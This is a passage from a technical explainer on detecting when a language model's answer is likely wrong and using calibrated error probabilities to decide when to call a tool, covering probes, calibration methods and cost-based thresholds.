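| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

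The detector trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were poor. On the missing-word task, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and did much worse than always predicting 50%. The school mathematics results are the best evidence on new tasks, since the task was new to both versions of the detector. More varied training raised the AUROC there from 0.62 to 0.75, which is useful but well below the results on familiar tasks.

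The score also responded to information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated chance of being right was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. A gate could use the same score after a search to decide whether to search again. Relying on it completely would be risky, though, because misleading hints for mathematics problems partly fooled the detector.

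Later researchers have mostly reduced the computation this design requires. Training the whole model changes it, so a system would have to run the altered copy alongside the original. Farquhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and fitted only a logistic regression to its final hidden state, which is also easier to reproduce. Others have used the intermediate layers as well, or trained a separate model to judge the answers. Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and warned that their methods might work less well on models that had. Most later tests use assistant models.

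### Does a model predict its own errors best?

A detector might only be learning which questions are hard for any model. If so, another model could estimate the chance of error, even though the model itself seems like the best judge of what it knows.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, reflects what that particular model knows. They used two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training text. On trivia questions that only one model got right, that model's average P(IK) was 0.46 for one model and 0.48 for the other. Both averaged 0.41 on questions that only the other model got right. The score therefore reflected something about the particular model, but not much. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. For one model's results, both detectors had an AUROC of 0.863. For the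 other's, the model's own detector scored 0.872 and the other model's detector scored 0.846.

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on larger and more recent models, training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. When they showed the detectors the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at detecting Llama's errors, probably because Qwen answered more MMLU questions correctly (83.5%, compared with 78.3% for Llama).

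To remove this advantage, they repeated the test with only the questions. Llama then predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so a detector that always predicted success would have been about as accurate. Still, neither study found more than a small advantage for self-prediction.

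If a model has no great advantage in judging itself, one detector can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models, including the models' names, the questions and the full answers, and called it a generalized correctness model. Its AUROC for Gemma3-27B was 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a detector trained only on Gemma's results. It also slightly outperformed a detector trained specifically for Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853), even though Phi-3-mini was not among the eight models.

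The detector's advantage over asking the model for its confidence varied by model. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.85 for Llama3-70B, but only from 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Developers should therefore first test how well the model's stated confidence predicts its errors, since it may work almost as well as a detector that needs thousands of labelled answers.

Detectors transferred less well to new questions than to new models. A detector trained on MMLU ranked trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the detector trained on trivia. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced the average error to 3.1 points. Similarly, in the arithmetic results of Kadavath and colleagues, the ranking carried over to a new task better than the probabilities did.

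### Checking a tool call before it runs

The detectors described so far estimate whether the model's answer is wrong. After a gate triggers a tool call, the model still has to choose the right tool and give it the right input. A detector that scores the proposed call could catch an input error, such as 326 instead of 362, before the call runs. It can't determine whether the call was necessary.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, called MICE, built from the model's intermediate layers. The logit lens converts a layer's hidden states directly into text, showing roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Early layers usually produce nonsense, and the text gets closer to the final call in later layers. MICE is based on the idea that a call is more trustworthy if it takes shape gradually than if it changes sharply at the end.

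For a model with 32 layers, MICE produces 31 preliminary versions of the call. A separate language model measures how similar each is to the final version. A classifier then takes these 31 similarity scores and the probability of the call's tokens, excluding tokens that only provide formatting. The best classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees.

Subramani and colleagues trained MICE on 1,500 synthetic requests for 50 software services and tested it on 750 more, using three small Llama models. They counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. The token probabilities alone were badly calibrated, with average errors of 18 to 31 percentage points. MICE reduced the error to about 3 to 4 points, but a simple adjustment of the token probabilities did about as well, so good calibration did not require information from the model's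 layers.

The layers helped more in deciding which calls to run. Subramani and colleagues gave the system 1 point for running a correct call, 0 for not running a call, and a penalty for running a wrong one. With a penalty of 1 point, MICE with the random forest did significantly better than the adjusted token probabilities for all three models. With a penalty of 9 points, it did so for two. With a penalty of a ninth of a point, it did so for none, because a better detector adds little when almost any call is worth trying.

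MICE needed only 300 training examples to beat one of the adjusted scores that used all 1,500. But for services missing from its training data, it was no better than adjusted token probabilities that used the full set. Token probability was the most important input to the classifier. In the logistic regression version, it did about as well alone as it did combined with the inputs from the model's layers. MICE therefore seems most useful when the tools are known in advance and wrong calls have serious consequences.

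Another method needs less computation and can be applied before the model writes the tool call. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool. They compared a new request's hidden state with each tool's average. When the two closest averages were almost equally close, the model was more likely to choose the wrong tool.

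On a standard benchmark, the gap between the two closest tools detected wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for the probabilities of the first tokens of the tool names. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well as the gap, but took more than twice as long as reading the prompt. Computing the gap added less than a tenth of a millisecond.

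These results rest on only 13 to 61 errors per model. For Gemma 3 12B, which made 13 errors, the AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.90. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore set no threshold. They also found that a separate text model given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the hidden states could. The gap may partly detect ambiguous requests, which can be found without access to the model's internals.

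Healy and colleagues waited until the model had written the call, then applied their small network to the last layer. It classified 86% of GPT-OSS-20B's calls correctly, but caught only 53% of the wrong ones. For Qwen-7B it was right 74% of the time, while a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time. The reported totals for GPT-OSS-20B cover all 2,411 calls in its dataset, which suggests that they include the training examples and that the network would do worse on new calls.

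Sampling did better on GPT-OSS-20B. Generating each call three times and checking for agreement caught 79% of wrong calls with almost no false alarms. The network is faster because it works on hidden states the model has already computed.

### Choosing a detector

The table compares the main options. "Labelled data" refers to the labels needed to train the detector, not those needed to test it or set a threshold.

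| Detector | Access needed | Extra computation | Labelled data | Score before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | None | No |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | None | No |
| Asking "Do you know the answer?" | Text | One short reply | None | Yes |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short check | None, or about 20 examples in the prompt | No |
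| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Almost none | None, but several sampled answers per training question | Yes |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Hundreds or thousands of answers | Yes, if it uses only the question |
| P(IK) | Model weights | One pass through an altered copy | 30 answers per training question | Yes |
| Generalized correctness model | Text | One pass through a separate model | About 10,000 answers per model | Only in a version that does not use the answer |
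| MICE | Hidden states and token probabilities | Text from every layer, plus comparisons | 300 to 1,500 tool calls | No, but before the tool runs |
| Closeness of the top two tools | Hidden states | Under 0.1 milliseconds | Two or three requests per tool | Yes |

The choice of detector often depends on how much access a company has to the model. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its hidden states and may not get token probabilities either. Without them, it can sample several answers and compare them, ask the model how confident it is, or train a separate model on the model's answers. With an open model, token probabilities are a natural starting point because they take almost no extra compute and several of the more complicated detectors are only modestly better.

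Developers can also combine a detector that takes little compute with one that takes more. In the example of 1,000 questions, sampling ten answers for every question would take 10,000 extra answers. If the first detector had already sorted the questions into bands A, B and C, the system could leave A to the model, send C to the tool, and sample only for the 300 questions in band B, which would take 3,000 extra answers. It would still miss the 30 errors in band A, so the benefit depends on how well the first detector identifies questions the model is likely to answer correctly.

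## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A detector can rank questions well and still return numbers far from the true chance of error. The numbers are usually easier to fix than the ranking. Developers can fit a simple curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using labelled answers held out from the detector's training.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is perfectly calibrated if, among all the questions to which it gives an error probability of *p*, a share *p* of the model's answers are wrong. Writing *p̂* for the detector's estimate, this means:

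P(wrong | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration using the chance that an answer is right, which is equivalent to using the chance of error. Developers can't check calibration exactly, because a test set seldom contains many questions with the same estimate. Instead, they sort the estimates into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and compare each bin's average estimate with the share of its answers that are wrong.

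A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the estimate on the horizontal axis and the observed error rate on the vertical. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose the detector returns 6% for every question in band A, 30% for band B and 90% for band C. These are the true error rates, so all three points lie on the diagonal. If it returned 8% for band B instead, that point would lie well above the diagonal, because the detector would underestimate the risk. Many published diagrams plot accuracy against confidence, which puts the same mistake below the diagonal.

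Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the estimate and the observed error rate, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. With 8% for band B, it is:

0.5 × |0.06 − 0.06| + 0.3 × |0.30 − 0.08| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.90| = 0.066

The ranking has not changed, since B still comes between A and C, and the AUROC is 0.87 either way. The largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, is 0.22.

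A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding when to call the tool. If it returned 30% for every question, its ECE would be 0, because 30% of all the answers are wrong, but any threshold would send either all the questions to the tool or none.

The bins can also hide mistakes. Suppose a detector returned 32% for band A, 30% for B and 25% for C, ranking them in the wrong order. With five bins of equal width, all three would fall between 20% and 40%. The average estimate in that bin would be 30%, the same as the bin's error rate, so the ECE would again be 0. With a separate bin for each band, the ECE would be 0.26.

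On small test sets, ECE can instead make a detector look worse calibrated than it is, because chance alone creates gaps between predicted and observed error rates. Even the perfectly calibrated detector would have an average ECE of about 0.01 on 1,000 questions like these and 0.04 on 100. A difference of 0.02 between two detectors on a few hundred questions is therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

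### The Brier score

Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises a detector that cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It is the average of (*p̂* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The detector with the true rates scores 0.109, and the one that always returns 30% scores 0.21.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration term − discrimination term

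The uncertainty term depends only on the overall error rate and equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between estimates and observed error rates. The discrimination term measures how far the three bands' error rates are from the overall 30%, and equals 0.5 × 0.24² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.101.

| Estimates for A, B and C | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score | ECE |
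|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 30%, 90% | 0 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 6%, 8%, 90% | 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |

The detector in the middle row has a much better Brier score than the detector in the last row, although only the last one is calibrated. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score can come from better discrimination despite worse calibration. It is sensible to report AUROC and a reliability diagram alongside the Brier score.

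### Fitting a correction

Raw scores are miscalibrated for different reasons. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues studied image and document classifiers and found that large, modern networks were often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new examples. Random forests, like the one in MICE, tend to be underconfident because they reach a probability near 0 or 1 only if almost all their trees agree.

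The three usual corrections adjust the detector's output without changing the detector. Two of them work on the log-odds, *z* = ln(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)), which is 0 when *p̂* is 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

**Temperature scaling** divides *z* by a constant *T* and converts the result back to a probability. With *T* = 2, an estimate of 2% becomes 12.5%, and 98% becomes 87.5%. Estimates move toward 50% when *T* is above 1 and away from it when *T* is below 1. An estimate of 50% never changes, so temperature scaling cannot fix a detector whose estimates are too low across the whole range. When a model chooses among many classes or tokens, the method divides every option's score by *T* before converting the scores to probabilities.

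**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input, replacing *z* with *az* + *b*. Changing *b* raises or lowers all the estimates together. Because *z* can be any number, Platt scaling also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy. Developers choose *a* and *b*, or *T*, to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the chance of error never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled questions by score and fits a non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared error. Where a higher-scoring group has a lower observed error rate than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns the merged group its average error rate.

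The miscalibrated detector from the example shows how the methods differ. The table gives the best fit of each to the 1,000 questions.

| | Band A | Band B | Band C | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 6% | 30% | 90% | | |
| Raw estimate | 6% | 8% | 90% | 0.066 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling (*T* = 1.38) | 12% | 15% | 83% | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| Platt scaling | 13% | 17% | 91% | 0.079 | 0.117 |
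| Isotonic regression | 6% | 30% | 90% | 0 | 0.109 |

Temperature and Platt scaling cannot separate bands A and B, because the raw estimates of 6% and 8% are so close that any smooth curve gives them similar values. Both methods improve the Brier score but make the ECE worse. Isotonic regression can put a step between the two bands, but its perfect result in the table is unlikely to hold in practice because it was fitted and tested on the same questions.

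Real errors are often more regular than this one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested networks on small photographs in 100 categories, and one network had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. The network was overconfident throughout, so a single constant could correct it, while isotonic regression had to fit a separate curve for each category. Isotonic regression should compare better with temperature scaling in a detector of wrong answers, which needs only one curve.

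More flexible methods need more data. Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling two, so both can work with small samples. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples, a rule drawn from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). With fewer, it can overfit. If the model happens to answer the two highest-scoring questions wrong, isotonic regression will assign a 100% chance of error to every later question that scores as high. Extra parameters can also make calibration worse. A version of Platt scaling with thousands of them raised the photograph classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

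A detector usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones, so a curve fitted to its scores on those examples will make the estimates for new questions too extreme. If labeled questions are scarce, developers can split them into, say, five parts, train the detector on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a detector that did not train on it. They can then fit the curve to all of these scores.

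### When ranking is enough

None of these corrections can make a poor detector good. If an easy question and a hard one both have a score of 0.4, any function of the score will give them the same probability. A correction that always increases with the score keeps the questions in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression would turn the detector that ranked the bands backwards into one that returns 30% for every question, which is calibrated but useless. Isotonic regression can also create ties between questions that had different scores, which can change the AUROC slightly.

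It therefore makes sense to work on the ranking first and then the probabilities. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues train a model to rank examples, then apply isotonic regression to turn its scores into probabilities.

Whether the second step is necessary depends on how the gate uses the score. Suppose a company can make at most 500 tool calls for every 1,000 questions. It should call the tool on the 500 highest-scoring questions, which are those in bands B and C whether the detector returns 30% or 8% for B. The raw scores are enough to choose these questions, and the company should also use them to break any ties that isotonic regression creates.

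Calibration matters when the threshold comes from costs. If a call is worthwhile only above a 20% chance of error, an estimate of 8% for band B means the model will answer it without the tool, and 39 fewer answers will be right. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) makes the same point about advertising. Deciding whether an advert's expected revenue exceeds its cost requires calibrated probabilities, but ranking adverts by how likely people are to click does not.

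Developers can also skip calibration by trying many score cut-offs on labelled questions and keeping the best one. That cut-off is tuned to one tool at one price. If the price changes, they have to repeat the search, whereas with calibrated probabilities they only have to recalculate the threshold.

Calibration errors affect a gate's decisions only when they move an estimate across the threshold. If the detector returned 57% for band C instead of 90%, the ECE would be 0.066, the same as when it returns 8% for band B. But with a threshold of 20%, the gate would still make the same calls. Developers should therefore check the reliability diagram around the threshold they expect to use, as well as the ECE.

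### Why calibration changes after a tool call

A calibrated estimate of *p* describes the answer the model gives without the tool. A tool call produces a different answer, with a different chance of being wrong. If the tool ran on every question in the example, the error rate would rise from 6% to 9% in band A, but fall from 30% to 17% in band B and from 90% to 37% in band C. The original probabilities were perfectly calibrated for the old answers, but would have an ECE of 0.16 for the new ones. Deciding whether to search again or warn the user therefore requires a second correction, fitted to answers given with the tool.

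Using a tool also changes the model's own confidence, and not always in the right direction. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to do so. The tool was web search for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a code interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems. They compared the model's average stated confidence across the settings, using only the questions that the model got wrong in all three.

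| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code often fails with a visible error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference could come from the type of question. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so its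 lower confidence there may partly reflect difficulty using the tool.

The results also come from one model with 3 billion parameters, and they cover only confidence in wrong answers, while calibration also depends on confidence in right ones. A model that became more confident in both might be no worse at telling them apart. Even so, a correction fitted to confidence stated without search would probably be wrong for confidence stated after it. With code, the model was still about 87% to 89% confident, on average, in answers that were all wrong.

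### Training a model to state better confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training search agents to state their confidence more accurately. They began with a reward that other researchers had designed for answers without tools. If *q* is the stated confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when *q* is 0, so the reward gives a model little incentive to find the right answer when its confidence is low.

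Their alternative always pays more for a right answer. It gives a right answer 1 point plus a bonus that grows with confidence, and gives a wrong answer 0 points minus a penalty that grows with confidence. The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, no reward for calibration | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| The same, with a fixed temperature of 1.5 | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
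| First calibration reward | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Reward that always favours right answers | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The first reward produced excellent calibration and ranking but halved accuracy. A model that often gives up with zero confidence is easy to calibrate. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose on Natural Questions but fell on the other two question sets.

Training with the second reward improved both accuracy and ranking, but the model's ECE of 0.303 is still poor. Its Brier score was also 0.303, whereas stating 45.5% for every answer would have given 0.248. The temperature of 1.5 is a weak comparison because Xuan and colleagues chose it in advance instead of fitting it to labelled answers. The strongest argument for this training is the rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, which no rescaling could have produced. Developers who use it should still fit a correction afterwards.

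The same reward improved calibration in an agent that used code for mathematics. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, it fell from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still high.

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how confident it was that the whole task would succeed, and scored each statement against the final outcome. On simulated household tasks, this training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

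Separate training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. Part of this gain came from knowing how far the attempt had got. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, the trained confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained model. The exact reward formula made little difference on the simulated shopping tasks. Six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and training without any of them gave 0.56.

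### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

Some tools return a measure of their own uncertainty, which a detector can use. Suppose a model passes a flower's measurements to a classifier that cannot distinguish among three possible species. The classifier picks one at random, and the model repeats it in all ten sampled answers. Because the samples agree, their semantic entropy is 0, but the answer has a two in three chance of being wrong.

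Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, address this by adding the two entropies together:

total uncertainty ≈ entropy of the answer, given the tool's result + entropy of the tool's result

The exact formula has three more terms, which account for uncertainty about what to send the tool and for what can be inferred from the final answer about the call and its result. These terms nearly cancel out or become small when the question makes clear what to send and the answer depends heavily on the tool's result. Both conditions hold for multiplying two numbers with a calculator, although a calculator adds no uncertainty, but neither holds very well for open-ended research.

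One test of the sum used 120 questions about iris flowers and a simulated classifier that guessed at random half the time. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.615 using the entropy of the answer, 0.806 using the classifier's entropy, and 0.845 using their sum. Most of the information therefore came from the classifier. In a similar test on diabetes, the AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.782 using the sum and 0.781 using the classifier's entropy alone.

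The gains were smaller for yes-or-no questions that the models answered with a retrieved Wikipedia passage. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy used the spread of the search engine's scores for the top five passages as a measure of its uncertainty. For Llama 3 8B, combining the answer's uncertainty with the search's gave an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.570 for the answer alone and 0.629 for the search alone. They suggest that the models could answer some questions from memory and had to reason about the passage for others, so the answer depended less on which passage the search returned.

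The method assumes that the tool's uncertainty is known and accurate, as it was for the simulated classifier. Many tools return only a result, and a tool that reports low uncertainty for a wrong result will lower the total when it should raise it. The total is an entropy, not a probability, so a developer would still have to fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to labelled answers that the model gave using the tool.

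### How well calibrated current models are

The most comparable recent figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which tests models on 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects and asks them to state their confidence. It measures calibration by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

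In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. An equally accurate model that claimed 94% confidence in every answer would have about the same error. The next two models had nearly equal accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone, but a developer who uses stated confidence to decide when to call a tool would have good reason to prefer the first of these two.

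When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared in 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. By February 2026, according to an encyclopedia article on the test, the error was 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49 for GPT-5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be due to higher accuracy rather than better judgement. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its calibration error will fall from 80 points to 40 as its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%.

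The test probably makes models look worse calibrated than they are in ordinary use. Its creators accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that models tend to get wrong with confidence. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, which can make a justifiably confident model look overconfident. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale, released a separate, cleaned-up version.

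Overconfidence also appears outside this test. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The model also invented facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. Developers who base a gate on a current model's stated confidence should therefore measure its calibration on their own questions and expect to correct it.

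## Setting the threshold from costs and from the tool's own errors

A high chance of error justifies calling a tool only if the tool is likely to fix the answer. Developers can work out the threshold from the fix rate (*f*), the harm rate (*h*), and the cost of a call.

### The threshold formula

A call gains a right answer with probability *p* × *f* and loses one with probability (1 − *p*) × *h*. The expected gain, in right answers, is:

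gain = *p* × *f* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

The gate should call the tool when this gain is greater than the call cost, *c*, measured in units of one right answer. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*f* + *h*)

In the example of 1,000 questions, *f* is 0.60 and *h* is about 0.07. The table gives the threshold at three prices. Its last column is the number of right answers minus the cost of the calls.

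| Call cost, *c* | Threshold | Bands sent to the tool | Calls | Right answers | Right answers minus call costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | B and C | 500 | 845 | 845 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | B and C | 500 | 845 | 820 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | C | 200 | 806 | 766 |

At a cost of 0.20 per call, the 300 calls in band B would add only 39 right answers, for a total cost equivalent to 60. Even at zero cost, a call is worthwhile only when the error probability is above 10%, because the tool makes some right answers wrong. If the cost per call equals or exceeds the fix rate, no call is worthwhile.

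A less reliable tool needs a much higher threshold. If GPT-3's fix rate of about 26% and harm rate of about 29% in the test by Mallen and colleagues applied to every question, free retrieval would be worthwhile only if the model's chance of error were above 53%.

To find *c*, developers can divide the price of a call by the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. If a call costs 1 cent and a right answer is worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, *c* is 0.05. If each wrong answer also costs 80 cents in someone's time to correct, the difference is a dollar and *c* falls to 0.01. The price should also include a dollar value for the time the user waits.

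The fix and harm rates also depend on how the model treats the tool's results. In one experiment, *ToolGate* gave a model that handles images a false report that an object was missing from a picture. The model's probability that the object was visible averaged 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a correct report. Telling the model to distrust results that contradicted the picture raised the average after a false report to 0.46. In the example, halving the harm rate would lower the threshold for free calls from 10% to 5.5%, just low enough to include band A. But telling the model to distrust the tool could also lower the fix rate, so developers would have to measure both rates again.

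### The general rule

The same reasoning applies to any two systems. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied image classifiers in which a small model can pass an image to a larger one. Their Proposition 3.1 says that the best possible gate passes on an input exactly when:

P(second system is right) − P(first system is right) > *c*

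In the proof, the expected cost of keeping an input is the probability that the first system is wrong on that input, and the expected cost of passing it on is the probability that the second system is wrong on it, plus *c*. Because the decision on one input does not affect the others, the gate minimises the total expected cost by choosing the option with the lower expected cost each time.

For a gate that controls a tool, the second system is the model using the tool. It is right with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) + *pf*. Subtracting the model's chance of being right without the tool, 1 − *p*, gives the gain formula above. If the second system never makes mistakes, the rule becomes *p* > *c*, which is Chow's rule for a system that may decline to answer.

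Jitkrittum and colleagues extend the result to several systems, where the best choice is the one with the lowest sum of error probability and cost. Suppose the tool in the example costs 0.05 a call, and a slower one costs 0.20 but leaves 5% of answers wrong in every band. For band A, the sums are 0.06 for the model alone, 0.14 for the original tool and 0.25 for the slower one, so the model should answer. For band B, they are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.25, so the original tool is best. For band C, they are 0.90, 0.42 and 0.25, so the slower tool is best.

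### Working within a fixed budget

Some companies have a limit on the number of calls instead of a price for each one. Wu and colleagues define the best allocation of *K* calls as the *K* questions with the largest gains, excluding any question without a positive gain. In practice a gate has to rank questions by their expected gain. In the example, the expected gain per call is 0.53 right answers in band C, 0.13 in band B and −0.03 in band A. A budget of 300 calls should cover all of band C and 100 questions from band B, for about 819 right answers. A budget of 600 should leave 100 calls unused.

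Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, every limit on the share of calls has a matching price per call that leads to the same decisions. In the example, a limit of 200 calls matches any price between 0.13 and 0.53 right answers per call. The matching price also shows the value of a bigger budget. With a budget of 300 calls, one more call would go to band B and add 0.13 right answers, so the company should buy it only if its price is below 0.13.

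Choosing the top *K* requires seeing all the questions in advance. When they arrive one at a time, developers can use past questions to find a cut-off that would have produced about the right number of calls. With 200 calls and questions in random order, saving the calls for band C would add 106 right answers, compared with about 58 if the tool were called on every question in bands B and C until they run out.

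### When the error probability gives the right order

Many gates estimate *p* but not what the tool will do on a particular question. Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues implies that such a gate is as accurate as the best possible gate, for any number of calls, if ranking the inputs by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the tool.

The condition holds if the second system is equally likely to be right on every input. It also holds if *f* and *h* are the same for every question, because the gain equals *p*(*f* + *h*) − *h*, which rises with *p*. In the example, the error rate with the tool ranges from 9% in band A to 37% in band C, but band C still gains the most from a call.

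The order can be wrong when the tool helps with only some kinds of questions. Suppose a search engine fixes only 5% of the errors in band C, perhaps because those questions are about private records it cannot reach.

| Band | Error probability | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 18 | 33 | −0.03 |
| B | 30% | 54 | 15 | 0.13 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 2 | 0.035 |

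The gate should now call the tool on band B before band C. If it can make only 200 calls, using them all on band B would give 726 right answers, compared with 707 if it ranked by error probability and used them all on band C.

Putting average rates into the threshold formula would be the same mistake. The overall fix rate is now 27%, so at a cost of 0.05 the formula gives a threshold of 36%, which sends band C to the tool but not band B. After subtracting the cost of the calls, the result is 697, slightly worse than never calling the tool. Calling it only on band B would give 724. Developers should therefore measure the fix rate separately for different levels of risk, although the order in this example is quite robust. Band B overtakes band C only if the fix rate in band C falls below about 16%.

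A language model may need help with a question but gain little from the tool it calls. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that passing questions to a larger model was the wrong remedy on PopQA, a set of factual questions that are often about obscure subjects, because both models lacked the knowledge. A search engine might have helped more.

A model can also use the right tool badly. On word problems with large numbers, Mistral 3.1 24B scored 0.51 when it decided whether to use a calculator, which it did on 5% of the problems. Wu and colleagues then used a detector trained on the model's hidden states to choose the problems most likely to need the calculator. The score fell to 0.48 with calls on 20% of the problems and to 0.43 with calls on 40%.

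### Tests with a specialist and with noisy labels

Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and a larger one on all the dog pictures but only a fraction of the others. A gate sent pictures to the larger model when the small model's confidence was low. This gate did about as well as the alternatives when the larger model was also trained on all the pictures, but worse when it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures. It kept sending the larger model non-dog pictures that were hard for the small model, and the larger model was even worse at those.

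A version of the specialist trained only on dogs was often highly confident about pictures of other things, so a gate that compared the two models' confidence could still send it the wrong pictures.

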